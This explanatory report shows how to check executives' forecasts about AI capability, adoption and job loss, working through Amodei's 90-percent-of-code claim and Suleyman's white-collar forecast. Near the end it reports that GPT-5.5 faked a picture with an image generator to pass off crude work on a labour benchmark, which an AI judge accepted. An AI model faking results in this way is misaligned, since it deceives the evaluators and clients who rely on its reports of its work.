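# How to assess technology executives' public predictions about AI capability and job loss

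## What executives have predicted about AI and work

Since 2025 the heads of several large companies have publicly predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon do most office work, or that it will remove a large share of office jobs. Some run firms that build AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and others run firms that mainly buy them, such as Ford and Verizon. They make these predictions in interviews, on podcasts and at conferences, usually in a sentence or two, and rarely say what would have to happen for the predictions to prove correct. News outlets then report the predictions in headlines, often in different words.

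That makes the predictions hard to check. People also use much the same language ("AI will replace accountants") to predict quite different things.

### Three kinds of claim

A capability claim is a prediction that AI will be able to do a task at a stated standard. Dan Schulman, the chief executive of Verizon, made one at a Ford event in Detroit on September 30, 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) quoted him in *‘This revolution is happening in years, not decades’* as expecting "some form of AGI in the next six to 18 months". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for systems that can reason and perform well across many fields, not just at single tasks.

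An adoption claim is a prediction that organisations will use AI for a task. In 2012 the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla said that "eighty percent of what doctors do will be replaced by technology" within a decade. The quotation appears in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects dated forecasts. Read literally, his prediction was about who or what would be doing doctors' work by 2022.

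A job-loss claim is a prediction that fewer people will be employed because AI does their work. For example, Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, said at the Aspen Ideas Festival in the summer of 2025 that AI would "replace literally half of all white-collar workers in the U.S." (Fortune, 2025).

Any of these can come true without the others. Price, reliability, legal responsibility and the work of connecting new software to old can delay or prevent the use of a capable system. Gartner (2026), a technology consultancy, found that only 17 percent of organisations had deployed AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. More than 60 percent expected to do so within two years. Gartner also expects organisations to cancel over 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or weak risk controls. If that is roughly right,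 a claim about what agents can do could be correct for years before the matching claim about their adoption is.

Adopting AI does not necessarily reduce employment. An employer can use the time saved to produce more, or move people to work that the software does badly. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions marks Khosla's forecast wrong partly because the number of employed physicians grew over the decade instead of falling by 80 percent. That is a weak reason, because doctors could hand most of their current tasks to software and all keep their jobs. A better reason, given on the same page, is that doctors adopted machine learning only as a narrow aid.

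Managers can also cut jobs in anticipation of AI, before any system can do the work. IBTimes UK's *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (2026) reported a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 99 percent of chief executives expected AI to reduce headcount within two years. Some may act on that expectation early, so a fall in employment would not by itself show that a claim about AI capability was correct.

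Schulman's sentence also illustrates several terms needed to check a prediction. He began it with a hedge, "I think". A hedge is a word or phrase, like "may" or "could", that lowers the confidence a speaker expresses. The phrase "some form of" leaves his confidence unchanged but broadens the prediction, so that a wide range of systems might count. The deadline is the date by which the predicted thing was to have happened, here the end of March 2028 at the latest. Until then the prediction is open, unless evidence meets the resolution criterion (the written rule for what would make it true or false) sooner. After the deadline, it is resolved. Farley's sentence has no deadline, so it can come true or stay open, but a checker can never mark it false.

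### Bold forecasts, partial retreats, new forecasts

In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive said that AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce, and Farley's forecast followed within weeks, as Fortune (2025) reported that July. TechRadar's *AI will leave a lot of white-collar people behind* reported that Amazon, Anthropic and the freelance marketplace Fiverr agreed with Farley, while OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia thought the alarm overdone. Predicted timelines shortened in early 2026. In February Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that AI would take over white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. In April Axios (2026) summarised Schulman as expecting AGI by the end of 2027 and humanoid robots in warehouses and on building sites within seven years. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, described Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario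 Amodei of Anthropic as backing away from their job-loss forecasts in May, and Suleyman as doing so in June. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, treated Suleyman's new position as a reversal, although his February forecast was about tasks and his June one was about jobs. Short deadlines returned in the autumn, first in Schulman's remarks in Detroit in September. In November Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, reported that Amodei was again warning about entry-level office jobs.

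In April, Schulman gave a deadline of the end of December 2027. On 30 September 2026, he said "six to 18 months", which means between the end of March 2027 and the end of March 2028. The September forecast sounds more urgent, and its earliest date is close, but its latest date is three months after the April deadline.

### Who hears the forecasts

Farley complained that American education focuses on four-year college degrees, said that entry-level hiring at technology companies had halved since 2019, and asked, "Is that really where we want all of our kids to go?" A school-leaver who believed him might pick a trade over a degree, and would have to choose long before anyone could know whether he was right. Schulman used his forecast to raise money. According to Axios, Verizon put up $20 million for workers it had laid off, and Schulman publicly challenged the heads of other Fortune 100 companies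 to match it.

Investors listen to predictions about AI too. In February 2026 Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a scenario in which AI keeps raising output while consumers lose the means to spend. The two analysts who wrote it called it a thought exercise, but millions of people viewed it, and it reportedly pushed down the share prices of major technology and financial firms. Because neither analyst was a chief executive, and share prices move for many reasons, this is only suggestive evidence of how an executive's forecast can affect markets. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 paper, argues more generally that exaggerated talk about a technology builds confidence among the people whose backing the technology needs, and that such talk always benefits some parties and harms others.

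*Beyond the AI Hype*, by the European think tank CFG, reports that AI was mentioned in legislative proceedings around the world 1,247 times in 2022 and 2,175 times in 2023, with the 2023 mentions spread across 49 countries. These figures include every mention of AI, so they indicate how much attention lawmakers paid to the subject, not how much any forecast influenced them.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, where a hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm. Its entry *Microsoft AI Chief Warns of Imminent Automation of White-Collar Jobs* lists Suleyman's forecast as a hazard. AI software wrote the entry's summary and its explanation of the label, and a notice on the page warns readers not to report its contents as the OECD's official view.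 The explanation bases the label on the forecast itself and on early signs of job cuts. This is rather circular, because the forecast becomes part of the evidence for the danger it describes. The entry also turns a claim about AI's capability at office tasks into a warning about employment.

### The hype cycle

Sceptics tend to call all of this "hype". CFG reviewed the literature and interviewed specialists, and found no shared meaning for the word. Some people used it to mean intense enthusiasm, some to mean claims about AI's performance that lack rigorous support, and others to mean a collective state of anticipation.

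The best-known attempt to model hype is the Gartner hype cycle, which the analyst Jackie Fenn introduced in 1995. It plots expectations against time on a curve that Gartner divides into five phases. At the "innovation trigger", a possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before any usable product exists. Publicity then produces some success stories and many failures, and expectations climb to the "peak of inflated expectations". In the "trough of disillusionment", trials disappoint, interest falls and weaker suppliers fail. Investors stay only if the surviving suppliers improve their products enough to satisfy early customers. On the "slope of enlightenment", companies learn what the technology is good for, suppliers release second and third versions, and more firms pay for pilots while cautious ones wait. The "plateau of productivity" begins when mainstream adoption takes off.

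Gartner places technologies on this curve every year. It put generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) at the very top in 2023 and close to the trough in 2024, according to THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024). The headline refers to AI services sold over the internet, which Gartner moved backwards from the slope of enlightenment in 2023 to the trough in 2024, citing problems with capacity, reliability and cost in the newer generative products. Even as expectations cooled, AI was quickly catching up with people on harder tasks in 2024, including competition mathematics, according to CFG.

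Researchers have tested Gartner's hype cycle and found problems with it. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined how Gartner had handled 46 technologies in its energy and utilities reports from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels, and power plants that turn coal into gas before burning it), they independently measured visibility by counting news articles and user interest by counting search requests. After comparing the results with Gartner's procedure, they wrote that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and suggested that Gartner base its placements on the curve on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own technology databases for signs of the cycle and found "incongruences" with what Gartner had reported.

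Neither paper shows that hype is imaginary. Dedehayir and Steinert wanted to keep the notion and look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within the life-cycle models that economists already use. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) cites a study of several thousand public statements about Dutch biofuels between 2000 and 2008, which found signs of this pattern in all three technologies it covered. The full sequence seems to be uncommon, though. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to wide use, and that six in ten of those that reach the despondency stage never recover.

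Even if the curve were more reliable, it would be little help in judging a particular prediction. Suppose a reader wants to know now whether Schulman will be right by March 2028. If enthusiasm for AI drops next year, an analyst can place the peak in 2026, and if it grows, the analyst can say the peak is still to come. The curve fits both outcomes because a peak can only be located after expectations have fallen from it. Shi and Herniman also point out that there is no settled way to measure expectations, the curve's vertical axis, and studies have used patents, press coverage and web searches. Nor does a technology have to reach the plateau at the end of the curve. In Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, the presenter says only that it "might actually reach" the plateau.

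Another problem is that the curve describes what people in general expect of a whole technology, while Schulman predicted one event by one date. A prediction like that can be right or wrong whether enthusiasm for the technology is high or low. Calling it hype may fairly describe the mood in which he made it, but the claim still needs checking.

### Simon's forecast of 1965

People were confidently predicting when machines would be able to do human work before any of the companies now building them existed. In 1965, Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Simon was a professor at what became Carnegie Mellon University, and later won the Turing Award in computing and the Nobel prize in economics. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions traces the sentence to his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*.

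Simon was a scholar, not an executive, but his prediction is unusually easy to check because he made an unhedged claim about what machines would be able to do by 1985. It proved false, since no machine in 1985 could do every kind of work that humans do. By then the field was in an "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest.

Simon had made such forecasts before. In a 1957 lecture written with his colleague Allen Newell, which Conversable Economist (2020) quotes at length, he said the world already contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create". The two expected extreme changes within about ten years, and predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by then. No computer beat the world champion until IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997, so a checker has to record the forecast as a miss. But it would also have been wrong to conclude from the miss in 1968 that computers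 would never win at chess. A missed deadline is generally stronger evidence that the date was wrong than that the event can't happen.

Simon expected machines to be able to do any job, but he did not conclude that workers in general would be worse off. His 1965 book contains a theoretical result, discussed in Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), that new technology will not lower the wages of all workers, and that it should raise average wages if capital (machines, in this case) becomes cheaper relative to consumer goods. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds a related idea in an essay Simon wrote in 1960. People and machines think in different ways, and it is better to give each the work at which it is relatively better, even where a machine could do both. Whether that reasoning holds for present-day AI is disputed.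 But Simon's critics could refute his capability claim in 1985 without refuting his view of wages, and anyone assessing an executive's predictions today can likewise check the claims about capability separately from those about the effects on workers.

### The order of the checks

A check starts with the speaker's exact words and the date, since a headline may have dropped the hedge or changed the kind of claim. The checker should write down the resolution criterion before looking at the outcome. The checker then compares a job-loss claim with employment data, or an executive's account of what AI did to the company's own staff with that company's record. The next step is to consider what the speaker stood to gain from the forecast and what legal risk may have shaped its wording. Scoring follows, and a correct prediction earns little credit if everyone else expected the same thing or if a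 simple rule such as "no change" would have been as accurate. A public list can compare executives fairly only after all these steps. The list inherits every mistake made in them, and its compilers may also look for forecasts that failed.

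## Finding the exact words: the forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code

Dario Amodei made the forecast on March 10, 2025, in a public interview with Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Journalists and researchers have since argued about whether it came true. Some call it a plain failure, while Amodei says it happened. They disagree so sharply because they are checking different versions of the forecast, which makes it a good case for learning to work from the exact words.

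### The transcript

The Council on Foreign Relations published the full transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Speaking of programming, Amodei said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", referring to a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that in a year "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

The first forecast is fairly firm. "I think" is a mild hedge, since people commonly say it about things they expect to happen. The deadline is September 10, 2025, the far end of the range. The second forecast is much weaker. Amodei said only that it may happen, not that it was likely, so nothing AI did or failed to do by March 10, 2026 could prove him wrong.

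News reports blurred this difference from the start. Daring Fireball's blog post *Claim Chowder* (2026) quotes Business Insider's story from the time, which opened with the weaker forecast, that AI "could be writing all of the code in our software in a year". The reporter kept a hedge ("could") but dropped "essentially", and put the weaker forecast ahead of the firmer one, which had a much closer deadline.

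A checker also needs to know what question Amodei was answering and what he said next. Froman had asked about jobs, and whether people would do more interesting things than before or sit on the sofa collecting a basic income. Amodei said he had "a fair amount of concern" and gave programming as an example. Right after the two forecasts, he said programmers would still have to specify what an app is for, make the overall design decisions, make new code work with old code and judge whether a design is secure. He expected AI to make human programmers more productive while those tasks remained. He thought AI would eventually take over the remaining tasks too, in every industry, but he gave no date.

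This report classes the 90 percent forecast as an adoption claim because it is about how much code AI would actually write. In it, Amodei didn't predict that AI would be able to do a programmer's whole job or that programmers would lose their jobs, so the forecast isn't wrong just because software companies still employ programmers.

He gave no probability for it either. Elsewhere in the interview he expressed "70 or 80 percent confidence", but in a different forecast, that within about two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields. Someone quoting from the transcript could easily attach that figure to the wrong forecast.

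### Whose code, and which lines

Amodei said "the code" without saying whose. The more natural reading is that he meant code in general, because Froman had asked about employment in general, and Amodei talked about programming as a field before moving on to every industry. But he may have meant Anthropic's code, since he introduced the forecast with "what we are finding".

He also didn't say which lines to count. Software companies keep their code in a shared codebase, and an engineer's change takes effect when someone merges it, or adds it to the codebase. One could count only merged lines, or every line written, including scripts that are used once and deleted. Suppose an engineer asks an AI model for a 200-line script to plot some results, runs it, deletes it, and then types a 20-line change to the company's product, which is merged. AI wrote 91 percent of the lines written that day but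 none of the merged lines.

The word "writing" is also ambiguous. If AI drafts a function and a programmer rewrites half of it, one company may credit the whole function to AI and another may credit only the lines the programmer kept.

These gaps are normal in a spoken answer, but they mean that "90 percent" could describe at least four or five different forecasts, some far easier to fulfil than others.

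### How the forecast changed in the retelling

*Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out* (2025), an article on the technology news site The Information, was an early check of the forecast. Its reporters interpreted Amodei as meaning "all code", although his sentence about 90 percent doesn't include the word "all". They asked Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, about the forecast, and Claude graded it F. Drawing on industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code and 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production, meaning software in actual use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the estimates are so far below 90 percent that they could be badly wrong without changing the grade. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs an AI start-up, told the reporters he wouldn't have been surprised by 90 percent for the visible parts of websites and apps,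 counting code that AI had only drafted, but he put the share far lower for the systems behind them.

The column said more than six months had passed, but it came out in the first week of September 2025, a few days before the deadline. With a gap this wide, the error made no difference, but it could have in a closer case.

Amodei returned to the forecast that month. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published in October 2025 by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, quotes him as saying that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. Amodei complained that people had thought his forecast false because the company hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers. He was right that the lack of firings wouldn't show the forecast was false. But he had now narrowed it from "the code" to Anthropic's code, and 70 percent would have fallen short even there.

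In October Amodei spoke with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, at that company's Dreamforce conference. He recalled the forecast and said that "within Anthropic and within a number of companies that we work with" it was "absolutely true". Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic. "On many teams", Amodei replied, "not uniformly". This was a considerably weaker claim, and he made it only because Benioff asked. Much of the press used the first answer. The Daily Star's *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025) gave the figure for the whole company in its headline and opening sentence.

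By early 2026 Amodei had changed his description of the forecast again. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned him about it in *Dario Amodei* (2026), he described it as a forecast about "lines of code", a phrase he had not used in 2025, and said it had come true "at least at some places". He also called it "a very weak criterion". He told Patel he had made the forecast eight or nine months earlier, but nearly eleven months had passed. A checker who relied on Amodei's memory would have moved the deadline from September to about the end of the year.

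### Greenblatt's check

Greenblatt read Amodei's forecast charitably, as a claim about Anthropic alone. This is a sensible starting point because Anthropic makes one of the leading coding tools and its engineers have good reason to use it. If AI wasn't writing 90 percent of the code there, it almost certainly wasn't doing so worldwide.

He then wrote down what he would count. He included the kind of code that Anthropic's employees write or might have written, probably measured by what goes into the company's codebases. This covered code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, as long as it was the sort a person might have written. He excluded code that models produce during their own training, and probably one-off scripts.

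He concluded that the forecast had failed on that definition. He believed that AI wrote around 90 percent of merged lines on a minority of teams, but that the average for the company was "more like 50%". The share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50 if one counted all code that was at all useful, including single-use scripts, but he thought few people would understand Amodei's words that way.

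The main weakness of Greenblatt's 50 percent estimate is that he based it partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, which readers cannot check. Another employee had publicly claimed 90 percent at a conference, but Greenblatt's estimate fits the company's later disclosures better. He advised against trusting Amodei's offhand remarks on the subject, because Amodei had an incentive to imply that he had been right. Greenblatt rightly urged Anthropic to publish the number in a formal document and explain how it had measured it.

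### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic staff continued to give higher figures than the company did. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads the team behind Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, wrote that he hadn't written any code by hand for over two months. For the rest of the company, he put the share of AI-generated code at "pretty much 100%". *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported his remarks alongside an Anthropic spokesperson's figures, which were 70 to 90 percent for the whole company and about 90 percent for Claude Code's own code. Cherny was probably describing the people he worked with, who build the tool and use it all day.

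In June 2026, Anthropic published the document that Greenblatt had wanted, *When AI builds itself*. It reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from "low single digits" before the first release of Claude Code in February 2025. According to a footnote, Anthropic's leaders had spoken of 90 percent or more because they included scripts and experimental code, while the new figure covers only lines merged to production. The footnote adds that the new figure may be too low, because Anthropic's system for tracing lines to Claude misses some of them and because other software, not people, generated some of the remaining code.

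That footnote is stronger evidence than any of the interviews, but it is easy to miss. The Decoder's headline about the report said that Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code, while the article correctly gave the measured figure as more than 80 percent.

The most recent number comes from the registration statement, known as an S-1, that Anthropic had to file with the US securities regulator in order to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed the first version on October 26, 2026, and an amended one on November 2, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. After the first filing, Ducellier (2026) put the 90 percent figure in a headline, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, but as a share of Claude's code instead of the company's. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*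 (2026) gives the wording of the amended version more fully: Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to the company's code in September 2026.

If "contributions" means roughly what "merged code" meant in June, Anthropic crossed 90 percent between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after the forecast and 8 to 12 months after its deadline. In October 2025 Greenblatt guessed it would take 9 to 15 months in all, so the threshold came near the slow end of his range or a little beyond it. The two terms may not match exactly, because a contribution could be a whole change of any size. A one-line fix would then count as much as a thousand-line feature.

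### Code in the rest of the industry

Other companies' figures are less complete than Anthropic's, and each company counts differently. Nolan quotes an OpenAI researcher, who posts under the pseudonym Roon, as saying that AI writes 100 percent of his code, but one person's habits are weak evidence of the share across a whole company.

Older software companies reported far lower shares than Anthropic. Nolan also cites Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, who said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30 percent of the company's code, and a similar figure from Salesforce. Nadella spoke a month after Amodei's forecast, so his figure is a baseline for Microsoft and can't show how much of its code AI was writing in September 2025 or is writing now. At the other extreme, about a quarter of the start-ups that the investment firm Y Combinator backed in winter 2025 had AI write 95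 percent or more of their code, according to its chief executive in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. These new companies had little old code to maintain, so they are a poor guide to what banks or hospitals do.

The best estimate that doesn't rely on a company's word comes from a study published in *Science* in January 2026. It examined functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) in the Python language on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. AI had written about 29 percent of the functions from the United States and a smaller share of those from elsewhere. Journal articles appear some time after the data is collected, so the share had probably risen by publication. The study also leaves out other programming languages and companies' private code.

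Daring Fireball revisited the forecast a year after Amodei made it, expecting to laugh at it, but conceded that AI might well be generating 90 percent or more of the lines of code written that day, March 13, 2026. No count supports this claim, but the reasoning is plausible. People were using AI to build apps and services that nobody would otherwise have written, so AI could be writing most of the code even if human programmers wrote as much as before.

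That possibility also makes the worldwide reading hard to settle. Anyone can write a short program that prints a million lines of useless code, and they would count as much as a million lines of banking software. A forecaster who wanted a checkable claim about the whole industry would do better to name a group of companies and count the code they merge. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, didn't name such a group either when he predicted that AI would generate 95 percent of all code within five years.

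### The verdict under each reading

| Reading of the forecast | Verdict at the deadline | When AI reached the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent of all code in the world | False: estimates from around that time run from 20 to 40 percent | Unknown; possibly 2026 if every generated line counts |
| 90 percent of merged code at Anthropic | False: nearer 50 percent a month after the deadline | Between May and September 2026 |
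| 90 percent of all useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Uncertain: probably closer to 90 percent than to 50 | Unknown; by June 2026 on the leadership's estimate |
| 90 percent of merged code on some teams at Anthropic | Probably true | By October 2025 |
| "Essentially all" merged code at Anthropic, by March 2026 | Did not happen: 70 to 90 percent in January 2026; "may" keeps the forecast from being false | No evidence yet; "more than 90 percent" in September 2026 |

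The first row is closest to what Amodei said, and the second is the most generous reading that still treats "90 percent of the code" as a statement about a whole body of code. The forecast missed its deadline under both readings. Amodei has defended the reading in the fourth row since October 2025, but it would have been an uninteresting forecast in March. Someone who hears "AI will be writing 90 percent of the code" does not take it to mean that a few teams at the company selling the tool will reach 90 percent.

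Even so, he was right about the direction of the change at his own company and roughly right about its size. The share of code written by AI there rose from almost nothing to more than 90 percent in about a year and a half. Dismissing the forecast as absurd in March 2025 would have been a worse mistake about Anthropic than believing it and planning for a year's delay.

### Share of code, productivity and jobs

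The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much of the work it does, though many people who repeat the 90 percent figure read it that way. Patel raised this objection with Amodei, using the example of compilers, the programs that translate what a programmer types into instructions a processor can run. In that sense, compilers have long written all of the final code. They made programmers more productive, but nobody could work out by how much from their 100 percent share.

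The share can also rise without AI taking over any of a programmer's work. Suppose an engineer who writes 100 lines of code a day gets an AI tool that adds 700 more. If the engineer still writes 100 lines by hand, AI's share is 87.5 percent. Whether the company is better off depends on what the 700 lines are worth, and AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

Anthropic's figures resemble this example. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but added that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Europa Press quotes the share filing as putting the third-quarter volume at more than 45 times the 2024 average. Engineers are unlikely to have become more than five times as productive between spring and autumn. If Claude wrote exactly 90 percent of a volume 45 times as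 large, the other 10 percent would be four and a half times what an engineer produced in 2024, which is too much to be all human work. So either Claude's true share is well above 90 percent, or much of the rest is the automatically generated code that Anthropic's footnote mentions.

Writing code is also only part of a programmer's job. If coding takes up 16 hours of an engineer's 40-hour week and AI does 90 percent of it instantly, the engineer saves 14.4 hours and can do about 1.6 times as much work. If checking the AI's code then takes five extra hours a week, that figure falls to about 1.3. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. Anthropic ran into this limit when human review of code became a bottleneck.

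Estimates of the real productivity gain vary widely. Amodei said at Dreamforce that teams were roughly ten times as productive, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Greenblatt guessed that engineers would get less than a doubling even if AI did write 90 percent of the code. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its newest model as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate such gains. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated the gain from the eightfold rise in merged code. Assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, he found that every standard economic model he tried gave more than a doubling of a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues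 disagree, and the assumption about quality is a large one, since by Anthropic's own account many of its staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025.

AI has been slower to take over the decisions around the code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in September 2026, when Claude wrote more than 90 percent of code contributions, the company said Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work.

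The link to jobs is weaker still. Amodei told the Dreamforce audience that a company where Claude writes 90 percent of the code usually needs "just as many software engineers", and perhaps more, because each of them can achieve more. He described a series of milestones to Patel: AI writes 90 percent of the code, then all of it, then does 90 percent of an engineer's work from start to finish, including setting up systems, testing features and writing memos, and then all of that work. Even at that point, he said, engineers might move on to managing the work. He does expect demand for engineers to fall by 90 percent, but only at a later stage. Nolan notes that openings for entry-level software engineers have declined as AI has written more code, but adds that other things affect hiring and that nobody has shown that AI caused the decline.

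## Deciding what would count as true: white-collar tasks in 18 months, and radiologists in five years

Unlike Amodei's forecast about code, many executives' forecasts don't include a number. A checker who has found the exact words therefore still has to write a resolution criterion, and its wording can determine the verdict before anyone looks at the evidence.

A usable criterion names the event, the threshold, the source of evidence and the date, and it includes a rule for what happens if the evidence never appears. One way to test a draft is to show it to two people who disagree about the speaker and ask them to judge some invented results. In one example, AI completes 60 percent of the tasks, but a person has to correct a third of its work. If one reader calls the forecast true and the other calls it false, the draft needs another sentence to settle such cases. The best time to do this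 is well before the deadline, because afterwards it is easy to choose the threshold that gives the answer one wanted.

### Suleyman's forecast as three questions

In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman told the Financial Times that he expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. He said that most tasks in white-collar computer work, such as those of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people, "will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months. The deadline is therefore mid-August 2027.

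*Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, a Fortune article (Angelo, 2026), soon overstated the forecast. Its headline said "all white-collar work" would be automated, where the forecast had said "most". The article also extended a forecast about tasks to careers, saying that law and business graduates would be "out of luck".

Suleyman's words are ambiguous too. His remark about human-level performance is a capability claim. "Will be fully automated" might only repeat that claim, but read literally it is a claim about adoption, because a task is not automated until people stop doing it. He did not mention employment. Readers have nevertheless taken him to be predicting capability, adoption or job loss, so it makes sense to write a separate criterion for each.

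| Question | Threshold for "yes" in mid-August 2027 | Source of evidence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI do most of these tasks at a professional standard? | On more than half of the kinds of task, expert judges accept AI's work as often as a professional's | Tests on real work, with human judges who don't know which work is whose | Open; existing tests disagree widely |
| Do firms let AI do them unsupervised? | AI does more than half of the work, and nobody checks it before use | A representative survey of employers | Probably far short |
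| Have the workers gone? | Employment in the four occupations is less than half its February 2026 level | National employment statistics | No, and Suleyman did not predict it |

The checker should fix a list of tasks in advance so that "most" has a definite meaning. O*NET, a public American database, lists the tasks that people in each occupation perform, and a checker could take the entries for Suleyman's four occupations and keep those done at a computer. For the adoption question, the checker should weight each task by the hours it took people in February 2026. Otherwise, automating fifty trivial tasks would outweigh leaving ten long ones to people. The employment threshold is a half because employment would fall by roughly that much if most of the work disappeared and the workers lost their jobs. Official statistics come out late, so the checker should accept figures for August 2027 that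 are published some months afterwards.

The capability threshold refers to kinds of task because an average score can mislead. An AI system could score 70 percent on a test with ten kinds of task in different ways. If it did seven kinds perfectly and always failed the other three, a firm could hand over those seven, and the system would have automated most of the tasks. If it instead succeeded seven times out of ten on every kind, the firm couldn't hand over any of them without someone checking the results.

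### Can AI do most of the tasks?

Whether a prediction about white-collar tasks counts as true depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's GDPval test contains 1,320 tasks devised by experts in 44 occupations. In one, an account manager prepares a price quote for medical equipment. The tasks take professionals seven hours on average. Experts compare AI's work with a professional's and choose the one they prefer or declare a tie. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reported a top score of 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which means the experts preferred the professional's work only about a quarter of the time.

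That review came out on February 13, 2026, the same day as Fortune's article about Suleyman. So anyone who checked the forecast against GDPval, with "more than half" as the threshold, would have marked it true almost as soon as he made it. Newer models have probably widened the margin. Either Suleyman predicted something that had already happened, or he meant more than GDPval measures.

The second explanation is more plausible, because GDPval's tasks are unusually self-contained. Each task comes with all the instructions and files it needs, apart from what is on the web. AI gets one attempt, with no client to question and no company policy to remember. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that if AI scores highly, professionals will delegate more and check more, but AI won't do their jobs from start to finish. About 5 percent of the tasks are also out of date, because they ask for forecasts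 of periods that have now passed and AI can look up what happened.

AI looks much less capable on the Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. The index consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for clients. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that they represent more than 6,000 hours of work, worth over $140,000. Human judges decide whether the AI's version of each project is at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index came out, the best system passed on 2.5 percent of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent less than a year later.

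Some of that rise came from a better test set-up. The newer models had up to 24 hours for each project, and a second AI agent criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out ($150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others). But Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so 15.8 percent probably understates what AI can do now. The score would have to slightly more than triple to pass 50 percent by August 2027, which is possible given that it has already risen sixfold.

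But even a score above a half would be weak evidence for Suleyman's forecast. The index uses projects whose results a judge can see or hear, which favours animation, product design and music over contracts and accounts. AI could therefore take over all of an accountant's tasks without changing the score.

APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, comes closer to the work he described. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and AI has to find the information it needs among irrelevant files. The top score in February 2026 was 30 percent. This test may be biased against AI, since its makers revised the tasks to make them harder for AI. Another AI system marks the answers against a list of facts that a good answer should contain.

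Using an AI to judge work is risky when a criterion depends on an absolute threshold. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its index and calibrated it on older models, where it matched the human verdicts. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of the work of a newer model, GPT-5.5, while human judges passed 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and its actual 3D model was crude. To catch that, a judge has to open the 3D file in design software, which AI judges still do badly. The AI judge ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it could be used to track progress, but not to determine reliably whether AI had crossed a 50 percent threshold.

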